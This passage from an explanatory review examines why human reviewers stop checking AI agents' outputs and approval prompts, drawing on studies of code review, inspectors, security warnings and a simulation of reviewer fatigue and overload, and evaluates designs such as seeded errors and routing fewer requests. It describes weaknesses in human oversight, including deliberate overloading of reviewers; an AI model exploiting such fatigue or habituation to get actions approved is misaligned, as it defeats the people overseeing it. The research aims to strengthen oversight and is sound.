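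The first three reduce the effort a check takes, and sometimes its efficacy. A test runs in seconds but finds only the errors its author thought of, and the author is often the agent. One developer said humans should take full responsibility for the tests, and then nobody would need to read the code. People who check only the plan can miss mistakes in how the agent carried it out, as participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study did.

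Trusting the agent with unfamiliar work is different because the developer has little ability to check it. One interviewee had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month before. They had read all the code, and the lines "looked legit." This may not be a lapse by the definition used here, because the developer did check the code and probably couldn't have found a subtle error.

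Two complaints from the interviews closely match terms in the effort-cost models. Developers found the agent's code harder to read than their own, and one compared it to reading someone else's handwriting. They also had to review everything again after asking for a correction, since the agent might have changed other parts of the code. Finding an error therefore means another full review, which should discourage reviewers from looking for errors, just as the effort of fixing a booking discouraged the travel clerk.

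Developers also reported checking more closely when the stakes were higher. On established systems, where many other programs depend on the code, they said they checked closely, and one reported reading and approving every line. Another was happy to let the agent "just run wild" on prototypes. These accounts could reflect good intentions rather than actual behavior, but the developers also freely admitted to skimming, which suggests they weren't merely trying to impress the interviewer.

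Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to agents that produce too much to read, not as laziness. In effort-cost terms the two are hard to tell apart, because in both cases the reviewer found further checking not worth the effort. The interviewees mostly gave their agents small tasks, so skipping a check during the work was probably less risky for them than for someone who leaves an agent running overnight.

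### Twice the output and thinner review

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its developers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per developer. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before the author merges it into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

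| | Before | April 2026 or latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with automated review | 19% | 84% |

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, because there were also more active developers. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled.

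Reviewers seem to have had a fixed capacity for careful review. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Approvals without comment stayed at about half of all pull requests, so nearly all of the fall in the share reviewed by humans came from reviews with comments. In the earlier period, about 11 of every 100 pull requests got no human review. By the end, there were about 310 pull requests for every 100 in the earlier period, and roughly 99 of those 310 got no human review.

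Silent approvals and missing reviews aren't always lapses. A reviewer may read a change carefully and find nothing to say, and late in the period the company began to let some changes through on automated approval alone, without asking a person to look at them.

He and colleagues found no sign that the company's code had suffered, as we might expect it to have done if human review had been catching many serious errors. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the week or two after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. The share of pull requests merged fell from 91% to 85%, so reviewers were not letting everything through, although authors can also abandon their own pull requests.

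These results count against the simple account that more AI output leads to less checking and then to a collapse in quality. The effort-cost models don't predict a collapse. If reviewers first drop the checks with the lowest expected benefit, they can skip many of them before much goes wrong. Automated review may also have caught errors that people used to catch, the AI tools may have improved, and some of the old human reviews may have found very little.

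But a change gets undone only after someone notices it was wrong, so a company that reads less of its code might discover fewer of its defects, at least for a while. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. They estimate that by April 2026 bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. This could even be a bad sign, but they can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

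The company's records don't offer much support for the idea that reviewers relaxed because they trusted the AI. He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, and found that those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review. The AI-labelled changes drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging. Changes of every kind got less review, which looks more like the effect of a growing queue. That fits Kurzban and colleagues' opportunity-cost account, but the records would look the same if reviewers ran out of time and weren't reluctant to think.

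Public code shows a similar pattern. Bodkin and colleagues examined projects from 224 organisations, where people other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so a relatively small number of prolific contributors probably produced it. Comments per thousand lines of code fell for both AI-written and other changes. Most reviewers surveyed for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) said they had more pull requests to deal with and complained of low-effort AI submissions from newcomers.

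### Food-safety inspectors late in the day

Records of checking go back much further in jobs without AI, and some cover the same person from morning to evening, which removes the main problem with the early and late catches in Anthropic's tester study. *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2017) examines 12,017 food-safety inspections by 86 inspectors at 3,399 restaurants and other food businesses in Alaska and in one county each in Illinois and New Jersey.

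Ibanez and Toffel compared each inspector's visits to the same business at different points in the working day. Inspectors had limited control over their schedules, since they had to visit businesses by due date and group nearby ones together. They also needed evidence to cite a violation, and told the researchers that they didn't invent violations. A drop in cited violations late in the day should therefore mean inspectors missed some or let them pass.

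Ibanez and Toffel report their final estimates in *Online Supplement to How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*. Inspectors cited 3.73% fewer violations for each hour they had already spent inspecting that day, or about 11% fewer after three hours. They also cited 5.0% fewer when a visit was likely to run past their usual finishing time.

An average visit produced 2.4 violations, so an hour's decline amounts to about one missed violation in every 11 visits. This is much less steep than the decline among Anthropic's testers. Inspectors are professionals doing their main job, they visit a new place each time, and they find something wrong on most days, all of which should help them keep looking.

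The two effects seem to have different causes. When a visit threatened to make them late, inspectors spent 4.3% less time on it but cited violations at about the same rate per hour. They apparently worked at their usual pace and left sooner. With each hour of inspecting already done, visits became 3.1% shorter and the citation rate also fell by about 1.9%. Wanting to get home can't easily explain the lower rate. Ibanez and Toffel suggest that inspectors may have been looking less closely, and that they may also have been less willing to argue with restaurant owners about problems they saw.

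Comparing minor violations with serious ones, which could directly make people ill, tests whether higher stakes protect against these declines. Inspectors facing a late finish cited 6.3% fewer minor violations, but their citations of serious ones did not clearly drop. Each hour of earlier inspecting reduced citations of minor violations by 4.3% and of serious ones by 2.9%. The threshold predicts this pattern, since a higher V keeps a check worthwhile as its cost rises. However, the estimates are imprecise, so the differences between serious and minor violations could be due to chance.

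Inspectors also responded to what they had just seen. Each extra violation at one business led them to cite about 1.7% more violations at the next. An extra violation two visits earlier had an effect of about 1.0%, and one three visits earlier about 0.7%. If a dirty kitchen leads an inspector to expect more violations at the next one, a close look there should seem more worthwhile. This fading influence resembles the faster of the two learning processes in Strickland and colleagues' model of how people judge an automated adviser.

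Ibanez and Toffel also consider an emotional explanation, in which a hostile owner puts inspectors in a worse mood and they are stricter with the next one. Under either explanation, inspectors found more violations on the next visit while spending hardly any more time there. A manager who tracked only the length of each visit would have missed almost the whole effect.

### Hand-washing and repeated alerts

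Hospital staff have to clean their hands at set moments, such as before touching a patient. *The Impact of Time at Work and Time Off From Work on Rule Compliance* (Dai, Milkman and colleagues, 2015) covers more than 13.7 million of these moments among 4,157 caregivers in 35 hospitals. Compliance fell by an average of 8.7 percentage points from the start to the end of a typical 12-hour shift. It fell more when the work was more intense, and it was higher after a longer break between shifts.

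Cleaning your hands takes hardly any thought, so the study reveals little about the cost of mental effort. It is still relevant because skipping a wash usually does no harm, and if a patient does get an infection, nobody can trace it to one missed wash. Ibanez and Toffel point out that hand hygiene is a secondary task that other people mostly can't observe, and that tired staff may save their attention for their primary work. Approving an agent's commands is similarly secondary to a programmer's main work, whereas inspecting a kitchen is the inspector's primary task and the result is recorded.

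The benefit of longer breaks suggests that rest helps, as depletion theories predict. But people returning from several days off may also care more about the job or have less work waiting, so this benefit doesn't establish why compliance fell.

Clinical alerts are closer to approval prompts. When a doctor prescribes a drug or opens a patient's record, software may warn of a drug interaction or remind the doctor that a test is due. Accepting the alert means acting on it, so the careless response is to dismiss it. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed how 112 primary-care clinicians responded to drug alerts and reminders between January 2010 and June 2013.

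Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder in a patient visit. The likelihood also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats, which the clinician had already received for the same patient that year. About a third of all reminders were repeats.

Dismissing a repeated reminder can be reasonable. If the patient refused a vaccine in March, the doctor learns nothing from the same reminder in April. But doctors who get many uninformative reminders may start reading all of them less carefully, including the useful ones. Approval prompts carry the same risk, because a request to delete a production database appears in the same kind of box as a request to list the files in a folder.

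Ancker and colleagues also looked for two patterns that a simple account of fatigue predicts, and found neither. Clinicians who saw more patients weren't less likely to accept alerts. Acceptance of a new reminder also didn't decline in the months after it was introduced, though it should have if people stop responding to anything they see often enough. The number of reminders in a visit and the share that were repeats mattered more than the total amount of work. This favours the idea that clinicians had learned how little a typical reminder was worth, though a doctor with six reminders and ten minutes may also have had no time to read them.

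## Telling effort costs apart from habit, false belief and inability

Suppose the travel clerk approves a booking that brings a school group home on 14 July, although the teacher's email said 4 July. The effort-cost explanation is that the clerk didn't think a check was worth the trouble. But the clerk may have mistakenly believed the AI never gets dates wrong, or clicked "approve" out of habit without deciding anything. Or the clerk may have compared the booking with the email and overlooked the extra digit.

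The agency's log would show the same approval in each case, but the remedies differ. If the clerk skipped the check because it wasn't worth the effort, a higher personal stake should lead the clerk to make it. If the clerk had a false belief about how often the AI makes mistakes, learning its true error rate should help. If the clerk clicked out of habit, changing how the approval screen looks should weaken the habit. A clerk who looked and couldn't see the error needs better tools or training, and a bigger bonus won't do much.

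A remedy that works doesn't always identify the cause, because it can change more than one thing. An on-screen message about a new bonus raises the stake but also changes the screen. A redesigned screen may make the clerk wonder whether something is wrong with the AI. Putting the teacher's email next to the booking makes a check both easier and more likely to succeed.

Effort-cost models can also account for false belief. A clerk who expects errors in 1% of outputs when the true rate is 10% may be weighing the effort of checking sensibly, but using the wrong error rate. Telling this clerk the true rate could lead them to check, while a clerk who correctly expects 1% would learn nothing from being told.

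### How people tune out security warnings

The strongest evidence for habit comes from research on computer security warnings. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues reported that activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning. It fell further with each repetition, but less when the warning's appearance kept changing.

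Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, scanned 15 people on five consecutive days and found that attention to warnings declined over the week, though it partly recovered overnight. They then ran a three-week field experiment in which 102 students installed and ranked three apps a day on their own phones, using an app store the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, a warning listed the app's permissions. The researchers had told the students to refuse any app whose list included one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or selling their browsing data.

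The students saw about five warnings per weekday. At the start, they refused 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, students whose warnings always looked the same refused 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing colour, layout or animation refused 76%.

Inability doesn't explain this decline, because the students had passed a quiz on which permissions were risky. As Vance and colleagues acknowledge, the students may have learned that the risky apps did no harm, since nothing bad happened to anyone who installed one. But both groups had that experience, so it can't easily account for the 21-point gap between them. The warnings contained the same kind of information and differed only in how they looked, which should matter if habit is the cause. Still, a flashing box may also seem more serious, or take less effort to notice.

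People can even tune out a warning they have never seen before. In *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019), 600 people recruited online sorted pictures of Batman into cartoons and photographs. After each picture, they had to dismiss a box showing their score. A single security warning replaced the score box after either the first picture or the fifteenth. When the warning closely resembled the score box, the odds that people accepted it were 2.6 times as high after the fifteenth picture as after the first, which works out to about 46% accepting it instead of 25%. Acceptance didn't rise for a warning that was about spreadsheet macros and looked quite different from the score box.

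Some participants saw a picture of a duck instead of a warning, and responded to it about as quickly after fifteen pictures as after one. This suggests that fatigue wasn't the cause, although a five-minute task can't rule out fatigue over a working day.

Strictly speaking, these experiments are about habituation, in which people pay less attention to something they see repeatedly. In an appendix, Vance and colleagues distinguish this from habit, a learned action that a cue sets off automatically. A reviewer might stop noticing a prompt, or might notice it and approve it automatically. Vance and colleagues also say habituation saves energy by filtering out things that haven't mattered. This is close to an effort-cost explanation, but the person never weighs up the case at hand, so higher stakes might not bring their attention back.

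Forcing people to pay attention can help. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, showed people the same dialog box many times, then put essential information in a field that had previously been irrelevant. People were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision if the box held them back from the risky option and directed them to the field. Some of the designs made people move the mouse across the text or retype it. However, these designs also stop people from saving effort by skipping the text, so their success doesn't show that habit was the problem.

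Outside experiments, people often obey warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users continued past only a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (Malkin and Egelman, 2018) surveyed over 6,000 people as they encountered real warnings. It found that people ignored warnings for many reasons, and that no single reason, such as habituation, was dominant.

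A survey could miss habit, because people who click automatically may not know why they did it. But most users rarely see malware warnings, so they have less chance to get used to them. According to Anthropic, approval prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. That makes the laboratory findings on repetition more relevant to AI agents than the browser data.

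### Prompts that leave out the danger

A reviewer can read a whole prompt and still be unable to see the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with AI agents and attributes 31 of them to prompts that showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything. In 80 of the 290 reports, though, the user had let the agent act without asking.

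In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of showing more information in prompts. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file called report.csv, then asks to send it to the auditor, who is an approved recipient. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays.

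| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| User's instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

People took more than twice as long when they had the full log, so many of those who approved unsafe requests with the short description were probably willing to check but lacked the information. The last display may have reduced unsafe approvals compared with the log, but the plausible range runs from about 20 percentage points fewer to 4 more. With that display, people still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, although they had all the information they needed to refuse them.

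Missing information may do less to explain why testers approved dangerous commands in Claude Code. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, so the danger was usually detectable, though the testers may not have been able to detect it.

### Fitting a lapse model to logs

A company could use its own records to estimate what predicts lapses. The outcome has to be a lapse, such as approving a booking without opening the customer's email, because an approval alone doesn't show what the reviewer did or why. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, and not from growing trust. If L is the probability of a lapse on one item, a simple model is:

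log(L / (1 − L)) = b₀ + b₁ × stake + b₂ × error rate + b₃ × error salience + b₄ × prompts so far + b₅ × minutes worked + reviewer term

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a lapse. Each b measures how much a predictor changes that logarithm. The reviewer term is a separate number for each person, higher for those who lapse more often throughout.

Vance and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to their field experiment to estimate the odds that a student would refuse a risky app. For warnings that never changed, the odds of refusal started at about 8 to 1 and fell by 2.7% with each warning the student had seen. After 71 warnings, the average number per student, the odds were about 1.2 to 1, ignoring breaks. That is a 54% chance of refusal, close to the 55% they observed. A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds.

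The reviewer term matters because people who see many prompts may differ from those who see few, as in Anthropic's tester study. Suppose a careful clerk handles 20 bookings a day and catches 60% of errors, while a fast one handles 60 and catches 20%, and neither gets worse during the day. Their combined catch rate is 40% over each clerk's first 20 bookings and 20% after that, because only the fast clerk is left. A model without a reviewer term would show a steep decline, which disappears when each clerk is compared only with themselves.

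Standard software often assumes that the reviewer term is unrelated to the other predictors, which isn't true of these two clerks. Adding each clerk's average number of prompts as a predictor helps. But no statistical adjustment can recover individual declines from a study like Anthropic's, in which each tester saw only one dangerous command.

Logs can also fail to show a decline in checking, because they leave out actions that users let through without a prompt. If every user reads half of their prompts and some users then switch prompts off, the logged reading rate is still half.

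*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared each reviewer's earlier reviews with their later ones, which avoided much of the problem of comparing different people. It covered 11,429 reviews of code by AI agents, written by 400 reviewers. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

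Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation. They argue that reviewers who had rationally come to trust the agents would approve more code but inspect it as closely as before. Effort-cost models predict that such reviewers would inspect less. Reviewers who approve more code also have fewer objections to write down. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly measure whether the agents' code improved, so rational trust remains a strong candidate explanation.

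### How a wrong model can find a choice that nobody made

Even a model that fits the data well can give the wrong explanation. *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* (Ritz, Frömer and Shenhav, 2026) reanalysed an experiment by Vassena and colleagues in which 22 people had 750 milliseconds to choose between two pairs of pictures worth different amounts of money. Vassena and colleagues had concluded that people deliberately settled for less evidence on hard choices so that they could answer before the deadline.

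Their model assumed that the amount of evidence people required stayed constant during each choice. Ritz and colleagues let this amount fall as the deadline approached, in the same way for easy and hard choices. The new model fitted much better, and the apparent effect of difficulty disappeared or reversed. Hard choices take longer, so the required amount has fallen further by the time people answer them. In a model with a constant requirement, this looks like a deliberate adjustment to hard choices.

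Ritz and colleagues then simulated choices from a model in which the value and difficulty of the options never affected how much evidence people required. When they fitted the original model to these choices, people still appeared to adjust how much evidence they required. The reanalysis was not disinterested, because Shenhav, one of the colleagues, helped to create the expected value of control theory, and Vassena and colleagues had used their version of it to argue against the theory's account of the brain. But the simulation is a strong demonstration that the original model can produce a false finding of adjustment, because the researchers knew that the simulated choices involved no such adjustment.

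The same thing could easily happen with reviewers. Suppose clerks check 80% of bookings at the start of a shift and 40% at the end, purely because repetition dulls their attention. An analyst assumes instead that they weigh costs and benefits, with some randomness:

probability of a check = 1 / (1 + exp(−(p × d × V − c) / 0.20))

The letters p, d and V mean the same as in the checking threshold. With p at 5%, d at 80% and V at $20, the model fits perfectly if the effort cost rises from 52 to 88 cents. It fits equally well if the effort cost stays at 52 cents and either the expected error rate falls to 2.75% or the stake falls to $11. The analyst could publish any of these three results, but all of them would be wrong. To tell such causes apart, the analyst needs measurements, or experiments that change one cause at a time.

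Ritz and colleagues also tested their method with model recovery, in which researchers simulate data from each candidate model, fit all the models to each dataset and check whether the one that generated the data fits best. The method favoured models with a falling requirement, but this bias was only about a tenth as large as the difference they found in the real data. Anyone fitting a lapse model should run the same test with simulated reviewers who act from habit, false belief or inability.

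### An experiment to separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would vary the stake, the AI's true error rate and the time on task independently. Suppose reviewers approve 120 AI-drafted bookings in a two-hour session, with the customer's email one click away. Half earn 10 cents for each error they catch, and the other half earn $5. Within each pay group, the AI is wrong on 2% of bookings for half the reviewers and on 15% for the rest. Everyone first practises with feedback at the error rate they will face. The same planted error, a wrong return date, appears at booking 10 for some reviewers in each of these four groups and at booking 110 for the others, making eight groups in all.

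At an efficacy of 80%, the $5 bonus makes a check worth 8 cents when 2% of bookings are wrong and 60 cents when 15% are. Only the second amount exceeds the effort cost of 50 cents, so the effort-cost account predicts that the larger bonus will help mainly where errors are common. It also predicts that the larger bonus will offset some of the decline late in the session. If reviewers are acting from habit, catches should fall late in the session whatever the bonus.

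Extra tests would help to distinguish the other explanations:

| Explanation | Extra test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | After practice at 2%, raise the error rate to 15% and tell only some reviewers | Those who know the new rate catch more |
| Habit | Show the planted error on a screen with a new layout but the same information | More catches than with the usual screen |
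| Fatigue without habit | Replace the first 100 bookings with other demanding work | As few catches as after 100 bookings |
| Inability | Show reviewers the booking they missed and ask them to find an error | They still can't find it |

The software should also record who opened the email. Experimenters should announce the bonus before the session so that the approval screen stays the same. They should tell everyone that layouts may change, so that a new one doesn't seem like a warning. They need to keep slow reviewers until the end, or the late groups will contain too many fast reviewers.

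The experiment would need many people. Let r₁ and r₂ be the catch rates in two groups. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of people per group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)] / (r₂ − r₁)²

Detecting a rise from 14%, about the rate among Anthropic's testers, to 20% requires about 610 people on each side of the comparison. If the bonus had the same six-point effect everywhere, about 1,220 people in total would be enough, because the four high-bonus groups could be pooled and compared with the four low-bonus groups. But under the effort-cost account, the effect should depend on the error rate. Detecting a six-point difference between the bonus's effects at the two error rates requires about 610 people in each of the eight groups, or 4,880 in total, plus more for the extra tests.

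### Planting more errors per person

Planting several errors per person would reduce these numbers by an amount that depends on ρ, the correlation between one person's catches. If ρ is 0, whether a person catches one error doesn't help predict whether they will catch the next. If ρ is 1, each person catches all of the errors or none. With k planted errors per person, the number of people needed is the original number multiplied by (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k.

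| Planted errors per person | People per group if ρ = 0.1 | If ρ = 0.3 | If ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 610 | 610 | 610 |
| 2 | 340 | 400 | 460 |
| 5 | 170 | 270 | 370 |
| 10 | 120 | 230 | 340 |

The analysis would then need a term for each reviewer and one for each planted error, since some errors are easier to catch than others. Hossain and colleagues included similar terms for their participants and scenarios.

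But extra planted errors change the behaviour the experiment is meant to measure. Ten in 120 bookings would raise a 2% error rate to about 10%, which would remove most of the contrast with the 15% groups. Reviewers who catch one will probably expect more and check harder than those who miss it. Differences between people would then grow, which raises ρ and reduces the saving. The errors also interrupt the long run of correct bookings that may cause habituation. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues showed each person only one warning in their first two experiments because repeated warnings would have made participants suspect the study's purpose.

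One compromise is to base the main comparison on each person's first planted error, since no earlier planted error can have affected their response, and to use later errors only to study differences between reviewers. Another is to run the study at work over a longer period. A clerk who handles 200 bookings a day sees 4,000 in four working weeks, so five planted errors would raise the error rate by only about 0.1 percentage points. If the clerk missed one, the software would have to correct it before the customer received a ticket.

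## Simulations and trials of ways to keep people checking

A reviewer has reason to check an output when p × d × V > c, where p is the error rate the reviewer expects, d is the chance that a check finds an error, V is the reviewer's stake and c is the effort cost of checking. An employer can raise p, d or V, or lower c. It can also make accepting an output take more effort, or use software to decide whether an output is checked. The evidence ranges from simulations without human participants to tools that companies already use.

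| Design | What it changes | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sending people fewer requests | c and d, through fatigue | Simulation |
| Choosing when an agent asks | c | Model and laboratory test |
| Seeded errors | p | In use at airports; mostly models for AI |
| Finding evidence for the reviewer | c and d | Online experiments |
| Requiring a first answer or a reason | The effort of accepting | Laboratory and classroom trials |
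| Breaks, rotation and separate roles | c, d and V | Proposal |
| Letting a classifier approve | Who does the check | In use, with company data |

### Sending people fewer requests

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable as requests pile up. The simulation uses 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as installing a package or deleting a folder. Turan labelled 42 of them safe and counted the other 83 as dangerous, because they either needed a person's approval or should never run. An automated guard gives each action a risk score. Actions with low scores run without review, and the rest go to the reviewer.

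The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action depends on ℓ, the number of requests so far:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer catches everything up to request C, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request. After 40 more requests, reliability reaches 20% and stays there. Turan tried three capacities:

| Assumed capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
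|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

All of these results are simulated. Turan assumed the fatigue curve, including its slope and floor, rather than fitting it to data from people. The table shows what would happen if reviewers tired in this way, but it is not evidence that they do.

The result requires both reviewer fatigue and a guard that is good at picking out dangerous actions. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, ten of them dangerous and spread evenly, and the reviewer has a capacity of 25. If the reviewer sees all 100, the formula implies that they catch between five and six of the ten. If the guard sends only the 40 it rates riskiest, including nine of the dangerous ones, the reviewer catches eight or nine. But if the guard picks 40 at random, only four dangerous actions reach the reviewer, who catches nearly all of them.

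The order of the requests matters too. In the formula, a late request doesn't affect how well the reviewer checks earlier ones, and even an exhausted reviewer catches a fifth of the danger. Extra requests do harm only when safe ones come first and tire the reviewer. If the reviewer saw the riskiest actions first, sending more requests could only help. An agent that has to wait for permission at each step can't reorder its requests this way, but an employer can easily sort a queue of finished outputs.

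The figures of 64% and 72% are a poor guide to real settings. Two-thirds of the actions in Turan's simulation were dangerous, while users of Claude Code approve 97% of the prompts they see. When dangerous actions are that rare, the best share of actions to send for review could be far smaller. The simulated reviewer also makes no mistakes at first, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session.

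Under effort-cost models, sending reviewers fewer requests may have another benefit, which the simulation leaves out. In the example with 100 actions, a good guard raises the share of dangerous actions among the requests from 10% to 22.5%, and a reviewer who knows this has more reason to check each one. Turan adds that holding back routine requests leaves reviewers better able to cope if someone deliberately overloads them.

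### Choosing when an agent should ask

Many agents work through a long task alone and leave the user to inspect the result. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise agents like this, and seven disliked it. When the result was wrong, people usually read through the steps from the beginning until they found the first error. They then told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid everything from that point.

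Zhou and colleagues built a model that places checks so as to minimise the user's total expected time. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i and will next check at step j. Leaving out later checks, the expected time for that stretch is

K + Σ P(m) × [(m − i) × D + F + (j − m + 1) × R]

K is the time to confirm the result at step j, and P(m) is the chance that the first error is at step m. D is the time to inspect one step, F is the time to explain the correction, and R is the time the agent takes to redo one step. The sum covers every step from i + 1 to j.

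In one of their tasks, an agent filled a shopping cart in eight steps. It got each step right 87.5% of the time and took 20 seconds to redo one. With a single check at the end, the first error forces the agent to redo an average of 3.4 steps, which takes 68 seconds, counting error-free runs as zero. A second check after step 4 cuts the average to 2.2 steps, or 44 seconds. The extra check therefore saves time overall if it takes less than about 24 seconds, even before counting the time saved on finding the error. If the agent got each step right 99% of the time, the same check would save only about three seconds.

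Zhou and colleagues then ran a laboratory test in which 48 people supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. The model's checks cut the average task time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds with one check at the end to 229 seconds. The extra checks saved about 29% of the time when the error came early in the task and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. People also completed each confirmation 38% faster, because they had fewer steps to think about, and 39 of the 48 preferred the extra checks.

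These results are about time and don't establish that people caught more errors. The model assumes that a user who looks at a wrong result will recognise it, but in the eight-person study, people failed to identify an existing error in five of 40 runs. In the larger test, six of each person's seven tasks contained an error, so participants had good reason to check. They might have treated the extra checks quite differently if the agent had made only one mistake a month.

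Counting only time also misses differences in how serious errors are. Replacing the wrong item in a shopping cart takes 20 seconds, but an email sent to the wrong client can't be taken back. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions could require a check before any high-stakes action, however accurate the agent is. Their participants also wanted more checks on important tasks, such as planning a trip.

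### Planting errors for reviewers to find

Airports have long used seeded errors. Software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and tells screeners whether they caught them. This is meant to counter the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare, which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues have found both in the lab and among newly trained airport screeners. In their lab work, short bursts of frequent targets with full feedback helped people keep catching targets when these became rare again.

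Seeding outputs with deliberate errors raises p, the probability of an error in the checking threshold. Suppose 1% of the travel agency's bookings contain real errors. A check is worth 16 cents to the clerk but takes effort the clerk values at 50 cents. If the agency plants errors in another 5% of bookings, the chance that a booking contains an error rises to about 6%, well above the 3.1% at which checking becomes worthwhile.

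But a planted error harms nobody, so a clerk who cares only about the customers gains nothing by catching one. To make up the missing 34 cents at a seeding rate of 5%, catching a planted error would have to be worth $8.50 to the clerk, whether as a bonus, a score that the boss sees or the satisfaction of not being fooled. An agency that plants errors without telling clerks how they did may therefore get less checking than one would expect from the 6%.

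Seeded errors can also measure how well people check. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend using them this way when natural errors are too rare to count. The paper also recommends recording false alarms, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every seeded error.

Measuring one reviewer's accuracy takes many test items. Suppose a reviewer catches half of 100 planted errors and wrongly rejects five of 100 correct outputs. According to Gan and Gan, the reviewer's d′, a measure of how well someone tells wrong outputs from correct ones, has a standard error of about 0.25. With the rate of wrong rejections held at 5%, the reviewer's true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 69%. If an employer ranked staff after a few dozen planted errors, the differences in rank would mostly be due to chance.

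A more basic limit is that seeded errors measure only how well reviewers catch the kinds of error someone thought to plant. If the agency plants wrong dates and misspelled names, and an update makes the AI quote prices in the wrong currency, the clerk's score could stay excellent while every price goes out wrong. Gan and Gan recommend planting the kinds of error that the organisation most needs to catch, but it must first know what those are. A second person can find unexpected kinds of error by carefully redoing a random sample, though slowly. At an error rate of 0.1%, that person would redo an average of 1,000 bookings to find one error.

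Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers who miss a planted error should take a break, change tasks or be retrained. They also suggest monitoring whether people review faster or disagree with the agent less often over time. As they acknowledge, this is a form of workplace surveillance, and managers could use the data to judge performance. Reviewers might then try to look better on these measures, for example by leaving a prompt open longer without reading it.

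### Finding the evidence for the reviewer

Software can do part of a check and leave the judgement to the reviewer. For fact-checking, it can search the web and pick out the relevant passages, which should lower c and raise d. It can also show its own verdict, which may lower p if the reviewer assumes the software has already caught any error.

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested both kinds of help in online experiments to see whether their AI fact-checker could still help people judge the 280 sentences it was unsure about. They compared people who worked alone with people who saw one of nine versions of its output. The groups averaged 72 people each.

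People working alone judged 69.3% of these sentences correctly, and those who saw only search results and selected quotations judged 73.3% correctly. When the AI's verdict was correct, the evidence raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

Showing more of the AI's work made people rely on it too much. People who saw its reasoning and verdicts along with the evidence were right about 85% of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than people working alone when the AI was wrong. Showing a verdict and confidence score without reasoning also caused overreliance. The software had warned everyone that its ratings could be wrong.

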